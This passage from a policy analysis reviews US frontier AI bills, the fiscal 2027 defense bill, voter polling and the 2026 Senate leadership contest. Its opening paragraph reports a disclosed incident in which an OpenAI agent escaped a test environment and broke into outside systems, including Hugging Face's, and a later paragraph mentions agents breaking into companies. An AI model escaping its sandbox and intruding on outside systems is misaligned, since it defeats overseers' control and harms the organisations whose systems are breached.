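Subramanyam was reacting to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which one of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records the accident and a burst of bills that followed or coincided with it. Ted Lieu, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the task force, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed that developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to shut them down.

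Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July, would create a framework for testing frontier models before release, along with voluntary incident reporting. It is clearly related to the 2024 bill, since Warner's office described both with the same phrase about "tracking and processing" AI incidents and risks. The testing is a significant addition that makes the new bill stronger, but Tillis, the earlier bill's Republican sponsor, is no longer on it. Lau and colleagues list Warner as the only sponsor at introduction.

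One frontier AI bill had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. They were two senators and nine House members, seven Republicans and four Democrats in all. The bill would clarify how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Companies like this kind of bill because it could reduce their legal risk and does not require them to share anything.

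Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took a very different approach in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Neither man had sponsored any of the five bills of 2023 and 2024, and their bill takes little from those earlier ones. It looks more like position-taking than the FRONTIER Act does, because nobody could expect a Republican Congress to pass it. Still, an extreme opening demand can make a narrower proposal seem moderate, and in November Casar called a ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

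On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer led ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, in a letter telling the leaders of both parties that the House "could and should immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, security and transparency (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Obernolte, Lieu and Sara Jacobs also signed. Most of the signers had worked on frontier bills since 2023. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

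The 2026 record therefore shows that a core of House members kept working on the subject and settled on more similar texts. It is weaker evidence of how committed they were in 2023, because AI agents had broken into real companies by 2026, and a member who pressed hard for rules after that might not have done so when the danger was hypothetical.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Supporters could again try to attach frontier AI rules to the annual defense bill. The House passed its version in July by 216–212, a narrow margin for a bill that usually wins votes from both parties. It would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for whistleblowers, and require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons. None of the AI provisions that Lau and colleagues describe would require a company to test a model because it was powerful.

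By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A separate bipartisan Senate bill came closer to regulating frontier AI. It would have the defense secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The requirements would bind only companies that chose to sell to the Pentagon.

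In late November, members of Congress were still arguing about export controls in the defense bill, a dispute that involved the chipmaker Nvidia (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips but do not regulate what American developers do with them. None of the 2026 frontier AI bills had become law by early December, and any that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

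### What voters wanted, and how much

Voters supported AI regulation throughout this period, but a poll on only whether people want rules measures how many do. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10 percent felt more excited than concerned. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up.

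Few voters who worried about AI were likely to base their vote on it. In September 2024, Pew asked registered voters how important each of ten issues was to their choice of president. The economy came first, with 81 percent calling it very important, and AI was not on the list. We can't know from this survey how AI would have ranked, but its omission suggests that Pew did not consider it an election issue. A member of Congress could therefore please worried voters with a speech and lose almost nothing when the bill failed.

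This had changed by the midterm elections of November 2026. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which over half of respondents said AI and data centers were a major or even crucial influence on their choice of congressional candidates. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent wanted safety guardrails and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

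The exit poll covered AI and data centers together, so its results include people who were angry about electricity bills but had no opinion on testing models for bioweapons risks. The House found it easier to respond to the anger about bills. On the day Trahan and Beyer sent their letter, it passed a bill on how utilities charge data centers for new power, according to the Associated Press.

Opponents also made it politically riskier to support frontier AI rules. AI companies and investors funded new political groups before the 2026 midterms, and the largest, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million by late 2025. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the group's aims as opposing state AI regulation and electing candidates friendly to the industry. A member of Congress who sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026 risked having such groups spend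 against them in the next campaign, a risk that hardly existed in 2023.

Democrats won both chambers, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, who had sponsored the 2024 bill on guidelines for outside evaluators, wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and asked for a "day-one plan" to support outside evaluation and consider a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable.

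Both letters are still statements of position. But a promise about floor time is a stronger commitment when a candidate for majority leader makes it to colleagues who are about to vote, because the winner will control the schedule and they can hold the winner to it. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to have as many as 56 seats, and even with 56 they would need four Republican votes for cloture.
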